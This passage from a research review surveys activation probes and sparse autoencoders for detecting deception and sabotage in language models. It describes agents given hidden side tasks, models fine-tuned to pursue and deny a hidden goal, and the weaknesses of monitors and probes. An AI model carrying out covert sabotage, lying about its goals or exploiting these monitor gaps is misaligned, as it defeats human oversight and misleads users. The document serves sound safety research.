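Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes to see which design choices mattered. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUC and the choice of facts for 2.5%. They conclude that the probes capture an intention to deceive, not particular content. But a probe that detects an instruction to play a dishonest character could produce the same result. Such a probe would also flag fiction, as the standard one often did. Leaving out the last five tokens hides the end of the statement, but the earlier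 activations can still carry traces of the instruction.

Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that probes may track a model's internal conflict rather than its hostile intent.

### Better results on sabotage

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) chose a narrower target: *knowing falsehoods*, statements that a model believes to be false. They collected 163,016 conversations and labelled each by whether the final reply contains a knowing falsehood. They balanced the two labels and controlled for conversation length and number of messages.

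Many of the conversations end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The answers "yes" and "no" each follow both accurate and inaccurate replies. The answer is false if it is "yes" after an inaccurate reply or "no" after an accurate one. The label is therefore an exclusive-or of whether the earlier reply was accurate and what the final answer is, so a probe can't learn it from either one alone.

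They tested the probes on AI agents doing computing tasks, some of which also had instructions to carry out a hidden task. After each action, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and scored both possible answers:

contrast = f(conversation ending in "No") − f(conversation ending in "Yes")

The rest of the conversation is identical, so a cue that raises both scores equally, such as an alarming topic, cancels out.

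The best probes had an AUC of 98.7% on the SHADE-Arena tasks and 98.0% on the BashArena tasks. The strongest text monitors that saw the agents' actions but not their reasoning scored 97.7% and 97.6%. The gap was larger at a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of harmless steps. At that threshold, the best probe on the largest Qwen3.5 model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3.

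Hollinsworth and colleagues set those thresholds on the test data, so a deployed probe might not keep the same false alarm rate. On BashArena, they also had to ask specifically about a hidden side task, because less specific questions caused false alarms.

Another of their experiments tests surface cues more directly. It used eight models fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. When a model with the goal denies it, the denial is a lie, but the same words from a model without the goal are honest, so the text alone isn't enough to tell them apart. The probes reached an AUC of more than 90% on five of the eight models.

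A probe might flag a model's denials by recognising the topic the model was fine-tuned on. One of the eight models can be used to test this, because it steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaves normally with users of the free service. The probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers and only 2% of those to free users. A probe that only recognised the topic should have flagged denials to both groups.

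The favourable results are compatible with those of Gupta and colleagues, because the probes, training data and method of questioning were all different. Running the newer probes on sarcasm and recitals would show whether the broader training data made them less sensitive to such cues.

### Uncertain labels

All these tests depend on someone deciding which texts are deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to evaluate a detector of strategic deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief to achieve some end.

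A misleading action may be only a reflex. A stick insect deceives predators without planning to, and a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may also be carrying out only a learned response. To tell a plan from a reflex, researchers would have to vary the situation and see whether the behaviour changes with what the other party seems to believe.

Researchers often get a model to lie by having it role-play a character, which makes it unclear whether the model is trying to deceive anyone or simply following instructions. A prompt may also change what a model believes instead of giving it a reason to lie, so a model that contradicts what it said in another conversation could be honest both times.

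These uncertainties affect what an error rate means. The alarms on recited lines count as mistakes only because Gupta and colleagues labelled every recital honest. Most people would apply the same label to an actor reciting lines, but the role-play probe was trained on scenes labelled "deceptive" in which a model played a liar.

Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid part of the problem by measuring falsehoods instead of intent. Smith and colleagues think such workarounds help but are not enough alone. Researchers would still have to establish what a model believes, and a falsehood detector would miss a plan that uses only true but misleading statements.

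### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* can help an auditor get from a probe's score to recognisable features. It is a network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For activations x, it calculates

z = max(0, A·x + c)

x = Σ_i z_i·d_i + c′ + e

Here z_i is the strength of feature i, d_i is the direction it adds to the activations, and e is the part of x that the features do not reproduce. Training sets A, c, c′ and the d_i to make e small while limiting the number of active features, either by penalizing their total strength or by keeping only the strongest few. One autoencoder that Fel and colleagues trained on an image model turned 768 activation dimensions into 12,288 features, with 64 active at a time.

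Substituting this expression for x into a linear probe's score for one token gives

w·x = Σ_i z_i (w·d_i) + w·c′ + w·e

so feature i contributes z_i (w·d_i). If a feature has a strength of 3 and w·d_i is 0.5, it adds 1.5 to the score. The term w·e shows how much of the score the features leave unexplained. If it is large, a list of the top features is a poor account of the probe.

The auditor still has to find out what each feature means in the text. Researchers usually collect the passages on which a feature is strongest and look for what they share. This can fail even for a direction that works well as a detector. Fel and colleagues found a direction that identified *sycophancy*, or excessive agreement with the user, with an AUC of 0.981. Yet its highest-scoring tokens looked much like those for random directions, and an AI model described them mostly in terms of formatting and text boundaries.

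A name based on such passages is therefore only a hypothesis. To test it, the auditor can edit the supposed property out of a text, run the language model again and check whether the feature's activation and the probe's score both fall.

### Pruning internal features

Developers can also build a probe from only some of an autoencoder's features. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) did this for spam and dishonesty, fitting a linear probe to the 1,024 features whose average strength differed most between positive and negative examples. They note that this selection rule can favour a feature just because its values are large.

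Training a probe on selected sparse autoencoder features doesn't reliably make it more accurate. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared such probes with ordinary ones on more than 100 data sets. The autoencoder features helped on some data sets, but adding them to a collection of standard methods gave no consistent improvement. Simpler methods also exposed spurious cues in the data about as well as the autoencoder features did.

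Marks, Rager and colleagues introduced SHIFT, a method that uses the features to correct a classifier, in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They tested it on a linear classifier that uses a language model's activations to tell whether a biography describes a nurse or a professor. In the training data, all the nurses were women and all the professors were men. The researchers identified the features that most influenced the classifier, and a person judged which of them had to do with gender instead of profession. The researchers then set those features to zero.

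On test biographies balanced for gender, the original classifier for the small model Pythia-70M identified the profession correctly about 62% of the time. Deleting the irrelevant features raised this to about 88%, and retraining the classifier without them raised it to 93%, about the same as training on balanced data. The method works without male nurses or female professors in the training data, but it requires a person who can recognise which features are irrelevant.

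Fel and colleagues replaced that person with an AI agent in a study of chest X-rays. Their classifier was meant to detect a collapsed lung from an image model's activations. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. In the 1,152 training images, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did.

Fel and colleagues took the 120 autoencoder features that best separated the two groups and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to rate each from 0 to 10 as a spurious cue. It gave 38 of them a score of at least 8, including features for drains, heart-monitor leads, text printed on the image and the image's border. The researchers used these features to find the directions in the activations that vary with the spurious cues. They then retrained the classifier with a penalty for relying on those directions, rather than deleting the features.

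The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing of the four combinations of disease and drain.

| Training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, with the drain shortcut | 33.3% |
| With penalties based on the agent's ratings | At least 56.0% for several versions |
| Ordinary, on balanced data | 56.0% |

Using the agent's ratings thus worked as well as using balanced data, without anyone having to label the drains. But each group had only 25 test patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points in a single test. An accuracy of 56.0% on the worst group is also little better than guessing, which suggests that the shortcut was not the classifier's only problem.

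Deleting an internal feature gives a weaker guarantee than pruning a sensor, because the same information can survive elsewhere in the activations. Fel and colleagues showed this with LEACE, a method that removes a property by making the average activations the same with and without it. After they removed information about the bird photographs' backgrounds from one layer, a newly fitted linear probe could barely detect the background (AUC 0.59). A nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98, and within two layers linear probes could detect the background again. LEACE therefore prevents a linear probe at the edited layer from using the background, but a nonlinear probe or a probe at a later layer might still use it.

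### What the model uses and what the probe uses

Decoding a property from a language model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. A model that scores job applications may represent an applicant's gender even if gender doesn't affect the score. To test whether it does, a researcher can change the activations along the direction for gender, run the remaining layers and see whether the score changes.

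Models do sometimes use a direction that researchers can read. Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment by Arditi and colleagues, who found a direction linked to refusals in several language models. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, while their general abilities stayed about the same. A direction may still be good for detecting a behaviour even if removing it has no effect, because the best direction for predicting a behaviour can differ from the best one for controlling it.

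A probe can rely on different features from those the language model uses, because it reads the activations independently of the model's later layers. Suppose c₁ represents a harmful request and c₂ represents the topic of security. If the later layers use only c₁, and the probe's score is 0.2c₁ + 0.8c₂, changing c₂ would change the probe's score but not the language model's answer. The probe would rely mainly on a property that the language model doesn't use. An auditor can test the probe by changing the activations it reads and recalculating only its score, but testing the language model requires running the later layers as well.

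Developers sometimes train a new probe to detect a suspected cue, such as role-play, and find that it works. This shows only that the information was available to the deployed probe. If that probe is linear, a direct test is simple. Let δ be the average change in the activations when the cue is added to a text. The probe's score then changes on average by

w·δ

and if this is zero, the cue has no average effect on the score, though its effects on individual texts may cancel. The result is only as good as the estimate of δ, which must not include the effects of anything else. To estimate it for the backgrounds of bird photographs, Fel and colleagues placed the same 64 birds on both land and water.
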